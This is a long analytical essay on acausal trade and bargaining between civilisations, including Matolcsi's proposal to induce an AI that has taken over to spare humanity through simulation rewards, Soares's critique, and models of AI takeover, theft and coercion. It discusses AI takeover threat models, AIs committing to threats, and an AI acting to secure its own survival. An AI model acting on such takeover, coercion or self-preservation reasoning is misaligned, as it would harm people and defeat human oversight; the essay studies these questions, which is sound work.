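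A gets exactly 10 with any amount of resources between one unit and about five. Beyond that, it keeps the additional resources for itself. With 100 units, it would spend just over five on B and end up with about 105 of its own good, compared with the 100 it could have made alone. Similarly, if Alice had 20 units instead of 10, she would still gain only 1.3 from her deal with Bob, but if Bob had 10 units instead of 5, her gain would double.

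With many partners, A can trade its extra goods with one that still has spare capacity. If A doubles its resources and makes 20 units of the goods its partners want, two partners can each make 10 units of the good A wants, so A gets twice as much as before. The argument for building a strong position therefore works best if there are many potential partners relative to what we have to offer. A very large universe probably contains them, but the argument depends on how many we can identify and expect to reciprocate.

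The terms also depend on how rare A is, because resources give a civilisation the most influence when few others can supply the same thing. A would accept as little as 1 unit of its own good for 10 of B's, since it could make that 1 unit itself instead. A partner would give up to 10 units of A's good for 1 of its own. A could therefore exchange 20 units of B's good for anything from 2 to 200 units of its own. If many civilisations can make what A makes and few want it, A will get close to 2 units, hardly more than it would have alone.

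All this treats acausal cooperation as a market, but *Universes can specialize* warns that it may not be one. The cooperators might instead all maximise a single combined utility function. A civilisation's influence would then depend on the weight the function gives its values, and producing more would not increase it. Suppose the function gives one unit of A's good the same weight as 20 units of B's. Both civilisations should then make only A's good, even though A is bad at making it. With one unit of resources each, they would make 11 units of A's good and none of B's, so B would do better on its own. The weights have to give B a reason to take part, which is why Treutlein derives them from a bargain.

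Trade could also be pointless if all advanced civilisations come to want the same things. Some might be better than others at producing those things, but each would already have every reason to do its best.

### Being easy to predict and easy to please

A civilisation has bargaining power only if others expect it to do its part. In the example with equal resources, B gives up 1 unit of its own good in the hope that A will make 10 units of it. Let *d* be how much more likely A is to do its part if B does. B expects to gain 10*d* − 1 units, so it should cooperate if *d* is above 10%. If A could make only 2 units of B's good, *d* would have to be above 50%. Being predictable therefore matters most to a civilisation that has no great advantage at making anything.

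One reader of *Universes can specialize* objected, as a causal decision theorist would, that our choices don't affect what other universes produce. The author replied that the beings in those universes are like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and could cooperate with us to exactly the extent that we would cooperate with them. If this is right, a civilisation gains by reasoning in ways that others can model, so that they can easily work out its policy.

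Having modest wants helps a civilisation in a different way. Suppose two parties must divide 100 galaxies and get nothing if they fail to agree. One values galaxies linearly, and the other's value grows with the square root of the number. The Nash bargaining solution gives about 67 galaxies to the party with linear values and 33 to the other. The party with diminishing returns is the weaker bargainer because it is less willing to risk ending up with nothing. But its 33 galaxies give it 58% of the value it would get from all 100, so it loses less than its share of the galaxies suggests.

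Some wants are so specific that they hardly compete with anyone else's. An agent might want one small structure in a great many universes, or one small universe used in a particular way. *Universes can specialize* suggests that if a tenth of universes are far better than the rest at producing most goods, the other nine tenths might mostly serve these specific wants. That would be the best use of an unremarkable universe, so even a civilisation with poor resources could have something to offer.

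Wants that overlap with other people's also take few resources to satisfy. If two value systems are linear in resources, splitting a universe in half gives each 50% of what it could get from the whole. Both do better if they fill the universe with a kind of society that gives each of them 80%. According to the post, such compromises probably don't exist between rigid goals, such as making paperclips, making staples and creating happiness. Emery Cooper, another expert quoted there, expects them to be very important, because many values concern groups of complex minds and so require many of the same resources. Cooper still finds it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise a great deal.

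### Being worth including

The Nash solution assumes that the whole deal fails unless everybody agrees, but some civilisations could cooperate only among themselves. Treutlein describes three agents who would each get a utility of 3 alone. Two of them can each create either 2.5 for each member of the pair or 2 for each of the three agents. The third can create only 0.5 for each of the others, and must give up everything it would have made for itself to do so. The Nash solution gives the pair 4.33 each and the third agent 5.67. The pair would do better without the third agent, getting 5 each.

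A civilisation that would receive a lot while contributing little can't rely on a general compromise to protect it. ECL provides some protection, as it did for the primitive civilisation in Oesterheld's example, but only if the group that might exclude it thinks stronger groups may exist and reason the same way.

An agent left out of a deal can even end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another of Treutlein's examples, a third agent gets 15, mainly because it happens to benefit from what two others do for their own separate reasons. When those two discover a shared goal and pursue it, they raise their payoffs from 5 to 8 and reduce the third agent's to 5. The third agent can't insist on getting at least 15, because the other two have no reason to go back to what they were doing.

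This makes it hard to choose a disagreement point. The natural choice is what each agent gets by pursuing its own values, but in this example no stable agreement gives all three agents at least that much. Treutlein suggests using the best outcome a party could secure if the others made whatever compromises suited them, without making threats. On that view, a civilisation's starting position depends partly on which other parties might cooperate without it.

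### Threats and commitment races

Threats could make the disagreement point worse still. For example, two players might get 3 each by pursuing their own interests and 4 each by cooperating, but one of them can also do something spiteful that leaves itself with 2 and the other with −3. If that outcome becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the player who makes the threat 4.75 and its victim 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have got if they had never bargained.

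Treutlein finds it reasonable to think that rational agents would refuse to give in to such coercion, and suspects that threats matter even less in ECL, where nobody makes one. As with Stormy and Donald, nobody gains by threatening an agent who is known never to give in. But it is hard to say what counts as a threat. Suppose that A will make B's goods only if B makes A's. This is an ordinary offer if A would otherwise have made its own goods, but it looks more like extortion if A would otherwise have made B's goods without getting anything in return. To tell the two apart, A and B need to agree on the disagreement point, which may be what they are arguing about.

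An agent can also gain power by limiting its own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives a reason to make commitments as early as possible to agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat unless their reputation would suffer too much.

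The race depends on whether an agent learns of another's commitment before making its own, rather than on clock time. Information is usually valuable, but here it can weaken an agent's position. A civilisation that models a stranger in order to trade with it may discover that the stranger has already committed to demanding nearly everything, and then has a reason to accept. It also can't bluff if others can observe its thoughts. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

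The worst outcome occurs when both sides irrevocably commit to incompatible demands. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Even a small difference between the two rules can prevent a deal. When A has twice B's resources, the Nash solution gives A 10 and B 20, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 10.25 and B 17.5. If A refuses less than 10.25 and B refuses less than 20, there is no deal, and A gets 2 and B gets 1. Civilisations in separate universes can't attack each other, but they could end up even worse off if they had also promised to punish unreasonable demands, for example by creating things the other side hates.

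Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such a foolish commitment before they are wise enough to see the danger. Everyone would benefit if all the agents waited and learned more, but each can gain an advantage by committing a little earlier than the rest. People today rarely carry out devastating threats, partly because they care about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves. An AI system might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and imagines how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

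*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, dismissed the problem on the grounds that a superintelligence can easily resist a stranger's influence by not simulating the stranger until it has made its own commitment. Within a few days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution could keep a clash from becoming a disaster if the two sides' demands overlap only slightly. That would still be useful to A and B, whose demands are very close together.

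### Safe Pareto improvements

A related approach accepts that demands may clash and tries to reduce the harm when they do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and some better off, whatever demands they would have made without it. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2026) explains that such changes are needed because credible commitments, which could help AI systems cooperate, could also lock in incompatible demands.

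A and B could keep their demands and add a clause that applies only if the demands are incompatible. They might agree that A will then get 9 and B will get 16, which is far better for both than the 2 and 1 they would otherwise get. Since both would prefer the other side's terms to 9 and 16, neither has a reason to want the demands to be incompatible.

But the clause also reduces what a side loses by being stubborn. If B turns down A's terms, it loses 16.5 without the clause, since it gets 1 instead of 17.5, but only 1.5 with it. If B responds by demanding more than it otherwise would, clashes become more common and A may end up worse off. The improvement is therefore safe only if both sides demand what they would have demanded without the clause, and each can tell that the other is doing so.

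This is already hard for two AI systems that can inspect each other, and distant civilisations would also have to think of the same clause independently. They may find it easier to agree that a disaster would be bad than on how to divide the gains, so the clause could be a more realistic aim than a common bargaining rule. Even with the clause, each would still have a reason to commit early to a favourable demand.

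### Who is the party to the bargain?

No one alive today can simulate a distant civilisation or decide what to do with a galaxy. Most of what humanity can offer will be held by whoever eventually controls its resources, whether a government, a group of factions or an AI system. People today have bargaining power mainly through their influence on how much this successor controls and how it will treat strangers.

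The successor may not be a single agent. *The Polarity Problem* discusses whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, through cooperation or conflict. For ordinary goods, dividing ownership needn't weaken anyone's terms. If two factions that wanted the same good owned A's resources and traded one for one with many partners, they would get 20 between them, the same as A gets alone.

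A civilisation can lose bargaining power if its factions compete to supply something that only one of them needs to provide. *Universes can specialize* imagines someone elsewhere who wants a particular QR code to exist in our universe. Suppose the buyer values the code at 100 units and making it costs 1. A united humanity could expect a price of about 50 if it split the gains equally with the buyer. But if many factions here could make the code, each would have a reason to undercut the others, and the price would fall towards 1. The factions might avoid this if they reasoned alike, because a faction's own decision to undercut would be evidence that the others were doing the same.

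Unity also affects how far others can rely on an offer. Suppose one faction controls 60% of humanity's resources and honours acausal bargains, while another controls the rest and doesn't. Strangers who can't tell the factions apart will expect 60% of what humanity could deliver. Strangers who can tell them apart will deal only with the reliable faction, which then loses little by being part of a divided civilisation. However, that faction has to hold on to its resources. A commenter on the post argues that societies which specialise completely for the benefit of others will be very rare, because they reduce their own rewards. This objection is weak against a civilisation with no rivals at home, but a faction that makes diamonds for strangers could easily lose out to a neighbour that spends everything on growth.

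If the bargaining rule counts parties one by one, a group might gain by splitting up. Suppose three agents divide one unit of surplus, and two of them want the same thing. The Nash solution gives their shared goal two thirds, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it half. Under Nash's rule, the goal would get only half if the two agents merged into one party. Treutlein's model avoids this by weighting each type by its prior probability. If a type splits into two with the same values and options, and their combined probability stays the same, the outcome doesn't change. Under this model, humanity couldn't gain influence by presenting itself as eight billion parties with identical aims.

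But people have different aims, so humanity needs some way of deciding what it wants in return before it can make a single offer, and a faction that loses this argument may get nothing from the trade. A dictator could settle the question quickly and make the offer easy to predict, but the trade would then serve the dictator's values. Everyone else could be better off in a divided civilisation that gets worse terms than in a united one that bargains for things they don't want.

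How a party gained its resources might also affect its bargaining power. *Universes can specialize* suggests that agents might honour deals that would have looked good before they knew who would be powerful. Such deals could make influence somewhat more equal, discourage coercion, and reward those who increased the total instead of seizing power. This depends on the same updateless reasoning as the bargain between Tom's and Eve's delegates, and we have no evidence that distant civilisations follow it. If they do, a faction that took over the universe by force would have less bargaining power than its share of the galaxies suggests.

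## What could humanity buy from a superintelligence with other values?

The party that takes over a universe by force could be an AI that humans built and then lost control of. Suppose it wants only paperclips. Nobody on Earth could stop it or offer it anything it couldn't take. But if the many-worlds interpretation is true, there are probably branches of history in which humans built an AI that shares their values and went on to settle the galaxies. Those humans could make paperclips for the first AI in return for its sparing the humans it defeated.

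### From a threat to an offer

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this bargain on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He imagined an AI that is about to turn the Earth into computers to finish an enormous calculation. Before anyone builds it, somebody promises that if humans build a friendly AI instead, they will simulate the hostile one up to the moment it decides whether to destroy humanity. They will switch the simulated AI off if it goes ahead, but let it finish its calculation if it spares humanity. The real AI has read about the promise and can't tell whether it is the simulated one, so it has a reason to spare humanity.

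On the blog where he published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson listed six ways the plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, its builders might have programmed it to assume it wasn't, or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He thought the plan would probably fail, but that with so much at stake it might still be worth trying.

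Nelson also found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, with the same experiences, and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr Evil's place.

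In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom briefly discussed the same idea as "anthropic capture", in which an AI restrains itself because it thinks it may be in a simulation. Matolcsi developed it into a detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and replaced Nelson's threat with a reward. If humans succeed, they will simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of these societies, they will watch what it does. To earn the reward, the AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and change its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It can then do what it likes with the rest of its universe. If it complies, the simulators will reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.

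The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. A real AI might later conclude that nobody is simulating it, but by then it would no longer be able to harm humans. Matolcsi would give another ten planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but would still give two planets if a human population survived, or if the AI killed everyone but kept conscious digital copies of people.

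### The price of one planet

Whether an AI should accept depends on how common the successful branches are. Let *q* be the total weight of the branches in which humans succeed, and 1 − *q* the weight of those in which the AI takes over. The AI gives up one planet where it wins and receives *R* planets where humans win. If its values are linear, it gains only if *qR* > 1 − *q*, which means that

*R* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

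At even odds, the superintelligence would accept anything over one planet. If humans succeed in 10% of branches, it would need more than nine planets, and if they succeed in 1%, more than 99. An offer of ten planets is therefore enough only if *q*, the share of branches in which humans succeed, is above about 9%.

Matolcsi says ten is a made-up number, and that successful humans could run more simulations if they concluded their success had been unlikely. If they ran ten simulations and gave the AI ten planets for each, they would give up 100 planets, which is just enough at *q* = 1%. An AI that adds up paperclips across all branches would value one simulation and 100 planets equally. For this reason, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the proposal's main critic, thinks the number of simulations makes no difference.

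Matolcsi agrees about such an AI, but thinks the first one to take over might not reason this way. It might follow causal decision theory and care mainly about how likely it is to be in a simulation. With ten simulations at *q* = 1%, simple counting puts that probability at about 9%. With a thousand, it would be about 91%. Humans could run a thousand simulations and pay a tenth of a planet in each, which would make the offer more persuasive to an AI like this without raising the total payment.

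### How rare are the branches in which humans succeed?

Soares's strongest objection is that *q* may be far smaller than our own uncertainty suggests. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building AI safely might only be unsure how hard the problem is. It might be so easy that humans succeed in nearly all branches, or so hard that they fail in nearly all, so the 20% need not be the share of branches in which they succeed. An AI that has taken over has strong evidence that the problem was hard.

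Soares supposes that humans could have succeeded only through 75 quantum coincidences, each with a 50% chance. Then *q* is 2⁻⁷⁵, and humans would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets in exchange for one. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so they would have to give up about four planets from each.

An updateless AI might still accept much less. If it reasoned as though it didn't yet know whether the problem was easy or hard, it would also count what humans would have given it if the problem had been easy. But if the problem was hard in every branch, those humans don't exist, and the AI would be honouring a bargain with people it once thought might exist. It would need the same reason to do this as someone who pays Omega after losing the coin toss.

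Matolcsi instead disputes the figure. A commenter on his side supposed that the risk of disaster would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. Tiny quantum events determine which child a couple conceives, so a few of them could change humanity's chances by about that much, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even an event in the last ten years that only made Soares miss a week of work through illness could change those chances by about one in ten trillion. If *q* were that small, successful humans would have to give ten trillion planets in exchange, which is only a billionth of what they would have, counting one planet per star system.

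Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very probably be enough if they could begin 50 years ago. He explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ was roughly the point at which survivors could no longer buy a single star for us with everything they had, not an estimate of our chances. His best guess was that saving a doomed world now would take more than 75 coincidences, but he hadn't thought about this in detail.

The answer therefore depends on how far back the successful branches split from ours. If we include only those that split off in the last few years, the survivors are almost the same people as us and have a strong motive to help, but there may be hardly any of them. If we go back two centuries, as Matolcsi is willing to do, success may be much more common, but the survivors are strangers. Soares adds that these strangers would have many other lost populations to rescue. Matolcsi answers that there would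 also be many more survivors to contribute, so only the ratio of successful to failed branches matters. This seems right about how much the survivors would have to give up, but it doesn't show that strangers would be willing to do so.

Soares thinks that if anyone buys our lives, it will probably be a coalition of kind aliens rather than other versions of us. Another commenter is more optimistic, and guesses that evolved species control about half of all resources and care a lot about not being exterminated. Even if they controlled only a thousandth, they could save a planet by giving up 999 planets in exchange. Matolcsi thinks we can take some credit for such a rescue, because our willingness to make this kind of trade is evidence that others are willing too.

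### Whom to pay, and who else is bidding

Soares also doubts that survivors could find out what the AIs in other branches want. He imagines that humans survive in 1% of branches, an AI makes paperclips in another 1%, an AI makes giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. If the survivors offer only paperclips in exchange, the other 98 kinds of AI have no reason to spare anyone.

But the survivors could divide the planets they give up among the AIs' goals. Suppose they use 198 planets, two for each AI's goal. The paperclip AI then gives up one planet in the 1% of branches where it wins and gets two planets in another 1%, as does each of the other AIs. The survivors give up about as many planets in total as they would if all the AIs wanted paperclips, provided they can guess how common each goal is. Matolcsi thinks they could do this by simulating how humans come to create such AIs.

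If the survivors guess badly about which AIs exist, and only a thousandth of the resources they offer goes to goals that real AIs have, they have to give up a thousand times as much. Soares expects them to do far worse than this, because it is much easier to imagine a plausible AI than to identify the ones that come into existence. One commenter suggested that the errors cancel out across many civilisations, since an AI that our descendants simulate by mistake may be the one that some other civilisation faces.

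Matolcsi replies that in the simulation version, the simulated AIs don't have to match the real ones. If a real AI can't tell whether it is simulated, it would give up a planet in the hope of receiving ten. This argument depends on the AI being as ignorant as the simulators about which kinds of AI really exist. If it could recognise itself as a kind that arises naturally, it could ignore offers meant for other kinds. Matolcsi thinks a young AI is unlikely to know more about this than a civilisation that has settled galaxies.

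The AI might also get better offers. In Soares's example, an AI in another doomed branch promises to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI will turn one planet into staples. It is hard to see how both AIs could gain from this trade if they have linear values and are equally good at making both things. Let the paperclip AI's branch have weight *a* and the staple AI's branch weight *b*. The paperclip AI gains only if 2*b* > *a*, but the staple AI gains only if *a* > 2*b*. Such AIs can both gain from a trade only if one is better at making what the other wants. Humans have an advantage over rival bidders because one particular planet can be worth much more to them than any other.

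A paperclip AI could also run its own simulations and reward young AIs that ignore the humans' offer. But the reward adds nothing if the young AIs also want paperclips, because the planets they receive would have become paperclips anyway. This strategy makes more sense for an AI that wants copies of itself to survive, and Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about that case.

Simulators with other aims are harder to dismiss. If the AI thinks that many different beings might be simulating it, it may follow the wishes of one that has no interest in humans, or ignore all of the possible simulators. Matolcsi thinks the AI would probably find few of these possibilities as plausible as a simulation run by successful humans, because humans would have at least as strong a motive as anyone else to simulate this moment in their own history.

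### Is the offer a threat?

Nelson's version is fairly clearly a threat, since the AI is told that it will never finish its calculation unless it obeys. A rational agent might refuse to give in. In his essay against these schemes, Soares also rejects threatening simulated AIs with torture, and Matolcsi agrees, mainly on moral grounds.

Matolcsi tries to avoid making threats by ensuring that being simulated never leaves an AI worse off. An AI that harms humans gets no planets, but he would still give it a computer to live on. For an AI that wants paperclips, this is an offer rather than a threat. At worst, refusing gets it no paperclips, and successful humans would have made none if nobody ran the simulations.

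The distinction is less clear with an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would ask this AI for much more. If it hands power to a successor that shares human values and will protect it, he would guarantee its survival. If it only leaves the humans alone on Earth, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it needlessly harms them, at most 25%.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in such a simulation, and that it would certainly survive in reality if it kept control. Harming the humans gives it a 92.5% chance of survival, and sparing them gives it 95%. Handing over power is better still if the risk that a real successor would betray it is below about 5.6%. Such an AI might therefore give up an entire universe because of a fairly small chance that somebody is testing it. But if it thinks that creating a copy of it and then probably switching the copy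 off is worse than never creating one, it could regard the scheme as a threat after all.

Matolcsi thinks everyone in a simulation should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the simulated Earths with actors or with people who aren't conscious, and otherwise to give any conscious simulated people a happy afterlife. The simulated AIs can't all lack consciousness, because a conscious AI would then know that it wasn't in a simulation.

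### What delay would cost

An AI that leaves the Earth alone may give up more than the planet itself. The quickest way to settle the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. If sparing us delays the AI by a year, some galaxies will have moved permanently out of its reach.

Toby Ord estimates, according to Matolcsi, that we lose about three galaxies for each year of delay, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Competition with expanding aliens could increase this loss. Matolcsi argues that they are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have reached us already, and so estimates that we lose at most one part in 100 million per year.

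If the AI would lose a fraction *d* of its universe, successful humans have to give it more than *d*(1 − *q*)/*q* of theirs.

| Weight of branches where humans succeed | Price of one planet | Price of a year's delay, at one part in five billion | The same, at one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 planets | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 11 million |
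| 1% | 99 planets | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in a million |
| One in a billion | A billion planets | A fifth of everything | Ten times everything |

Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute for humanity to spend one part in ten million of its resources on this. At Ord's figure, that would compensate the AI for a year's delay if *q* is above about 0.2%. At the higher figure, *q* would need to exceed about 9%. The bargain is therefore much less secure if the AI is in a hurry. If humans succeed in one branch in a billion, they could easily offer enough in exchange for a planet, but might have to give up a fifth of their universe for a year's delay.

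The delay might not matter much in practice. A careful AI would want to be sure that its probes will keep its goals before it sends them out, because it can't call them back. Making sure of this could take longer than building factories on Mars instead of on Earth. Losing a few galaxies at the edge of its reach might also make little difference to its goals.

### Which part of a person would pay?

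The bargain requires successful humans who want to buy as well as an AI willing to sell. If the humans weigh the branches as the AI does, they lose *qR* planets and gain 1 − *q* surviving Earths. These amounts are equal at the smallest *R* the AI would accept, so the deal is then worthwhile if a surviving Earth is worth more to the humans than one more planet in a universe where they already have plenty.

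For a total utilitarian, saving the Earth is almost certainly not worth giving up another planet. On Bostrom's more generous estimate, a planet-sized computer could support 10²⁵ simulated people, while the Earth has about eight billion. A surviving Earth would then be worth less than a trillionth of a planet used as efficiently as possible. Even if only biological people count, another planet might hold about as many as the Earth, so the utilitarian would gain nothing from the exchange.

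Someone who wants people already alive to survive sees the deal differently, because another planet full of strangers doesn't make up for the deaths of their friends and their friends' children. Matolcsi says that the utilitarian faction in his inner moral parliament has no interest in the deal, and that he proposes it for the sake of his common-sense intuitions. This is also why he would give up more resources for people who keep their bodies and their freedom than for digital copies. If the deal takes only a billionth of humanity's resources, the common-sense faction could provide them from its own share and leave nearly everything to the utilitarian faction.

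Soares thinks survivors may prefer to spend the resources on themselves. He guesses that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can do more together than apart. Matolcsi answers that not everybody has to agree, since those who want to rescue other branches can use their own resources. He also thinks people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they wouldn't spend a billionth of the future's resources to prevent this.

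Keeping the promise may be harder than making it. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he expects to feel differently once he and his friends are safe. A million years later, ten planets might seem far too much to give to people in another branch. One commenter compared this to a child ordering his adult self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that if the child had asked for only one part in a hundred million, the adult would usually agree. The commenter answered that a rich adult hardly misses a small fraction of his money, whereas a future utilitarian would count that fraction as a full loss.

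Humans must also offer more if the AI doubts that they will keep their promise. If it thinks successful humans will keep it with probability *h*, it gains only if *R* > (1 − *q*)/(*qh*). With *q* at 1% and *h* at 50%, the minimum offer for a planet rises from 99 to 198. Successful humans could still provide this much, so they don't have to be especially trustworthy if they are rich enough. Some commenters advised against any firm commitment, because acausal trade could be dangerous and we don't yet understand it. They would promise only to think carefully about the scheme after humans had succeeded. Matolcsi worries that he would then decide he had been a total utilitarian all along.

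### Trade and theft when humans can respond

An AI that humans can still punish can have a reason to trade with them even if it doesn't believe in other branches. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that doesn't care about people but needs their zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity.

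The AI's choice depends on whether it expects the humans to carry out the punishment. Suppose they would lose 10 units from the theft. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI takes only 4 units, they will do it, so the AI buys the zinc. If it takes 12, they are better off accepting the loss, so the AI steals the zinc.

A superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, but Thompson argues that it could still have reasons to hold back. If humans can move to the territory of a rival AI, it will take less to stop them from leaving. If they can't leave, it may treat them as a ruler treats taxpayers. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the means or the will to produce, and *T* what it could collect in every period by taxing them. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain in the next period compared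 with the same gain now. It chooses taxation if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI taxes as long as *δ* is at least one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI that will deal with humans only once can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. If they make only as much as they need to live on, it may have to pay them in advance to make more. On this account, the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI or escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient.

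The argument about patience works only if the AI is better off with human producers than without them. If it could use the same land and energy to make more zinc with machines, *s* would be larger than *T*. The more patient the AI was, the more reason it would then have to steal from us and get rid of us. Thompson answers that the AI's attention would be better spent on work such as interstellar engineering, so it would do better to leave simple work to humans. This explains why the AI wouldn't make zinc itself, but not why it wouldn't build simple machines to make it.

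Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need anything from humans but harms them as a side effect. Humans could then pay it to stop. This is close to Matolcsi's proposal, except that the people in danger have to pay. If the AI can take everything they own, they have nothing to pay with. Matolcsi's bargain is meant for this case, because the payment comes from humans the AI can't rob.

### What the bargain would not secure

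Even if the AI accepts, humans keep only the Earth. Someone like Ana, who wants as many happy lives as possible, would still lose almost everything she cares about, since one planet is a negligible fraction of what humans could have reached. Matolcsi therefore thinks we should try just as hard to prevent an AI from taking over.

The bargain would also do little to protect people during the takeover. Suppose that killing a tenth of humanity would reduce the payment to the AI from 100 planets to 90, but would make the AI one part in a billion more likely to gain control of 10²² planets. That added chance is worth ten trillion planets in expectation, so an AI in a race with its rivals would accept the smaller payment. Matolcsi endorses another researcher's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

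Some AIs may have goals that humans couldn't agree to serve. One might want to do something terrible with its ten planets, or care only about controlling the particular humans in its own world. Matolcsi would look for a substitute, such as offering 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones to an AI that loves fox hunting, but he accepts there might be no tolerable deal. Other AIs may never take the argument seriously. Plenty of people are shrewd about politics and deception but wouldn't give up anything for a hypothetical simulator, and an AI could be like them.

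Matolcsi considers his argument a strong case against being more than 80% sure that an AI that took over would kill everyone. Suppose the argument depends on three conditions: the AI takes the simulation argument seriously, successful humans are common and generous enough to compensate the AI for sparing us, and no rival offer or unacceptable goal gets in the way. If each condition independently has a 60% chance of holding, all three hold about 22% of the time. If the AI had no other reason to spare us, that would be just enough to support his conclusion, but a 50% chance for each would not be.

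## Should a civilisation maximise its position or follow shared norms?

In a bargain to get the Earth back from a hostile superintelligence, each side tries to get what it wants while giving up little. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that this may be the wrong way for a newcomer to approach the rest of the universe. If older and far more powerful beings already have norms, a civilisation might do better to work out what those norms require and comply, even where it could get more by bargaining hard. The paper is a draft in outline form, and Bostrom presents it as an exploration that leaves out many relevant considerations.

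### Why there is probably a host

The members of the cosmic host, whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, could be civilisations the size of galaxies, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because any one of several conditions would be enough. If we live in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of the universe's early expansion also predict a vast number of other universes. Someone who gave these three possibilities probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of a host at 72%. Bostrom relies much less on nearby aliens, since he thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any.

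Humans might also build a superintelligence that joins the host or makes up all of it. The norms would then depend partly on us.

The host needn't control our region. It may be too far away, or it may choose not to interfere. Suppose two parents hope their child will take over the family farm, and they could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse out of respect for the child, but still care a great deal about what the child chooses.

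A host can influence places it doesn't control if the people there care about places it does control. It predicts how those people will behave and acts accordingly in its own region. Suppose it controls a million galaxies and creates more happy lives there if it predicts that Ana's civilisation will treat animals well. Ana wants more happy lives to exist, wherever they are, so she has a reason to treat animals well. The host can't influence Ben this way if he cares only about his own society.

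Its members might agree on norms because they have come to want the same things. For example, societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might all end up with similar values. AIs that escape their makers' control might also nearly all go wrong in similar ways. Members with different aims could still coordinate by predicting one another. Even enemies can support a common norm, as when two countries at war both wish that someone were strong enough to make them stop.

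### Norms without simulations

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, also expects widely shared norms to matter more than bargains between pairs of civilisations. In the usual account of acausal trade, civilisation A simulates B, which is simulating A, and so on without end. Critch points out that they could instead reason about each other, which takes far less computation and can finish.

The proof he recommends for this is called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everybody upholds a certain norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose the agents' policy is

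□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

In words, they uphold the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. If *x* is true, □*x* → *x* is trivially true. So anyone who could prove *x* could also prove □*x* → *x*, and the policy would then make *x* true. This establishes □*x* → *x*. The agents can follow this reasoning too, so they can prove □*x* → *x* and, under the policy, they uphold the norm.

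This avoids the endless loop, but it assumes that the agents already have a suitable policy, and it works equally well for any norm. A reviewer of the post agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation but doubted that real agents would coordinate through proofs. Searching for proofs is too hard, and nobody knows how to extend such results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

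Critch also thinks that a civilisation should produce what distant civilisations value in general, instead of serving one partner at a time. Suppose one partner in a thousand wants paperclips and would offer 10 units for them, while half of all partners would offer 0.1 units to a civilisation that leaves its neighbours alone. With a thousand partners, a civilisation would receive 10 units for making paperclips and 50 for leaving its neighbours alone. Civilisations can also refuse to trade with anyone who behaves badly, which gives each some influence over the norms.

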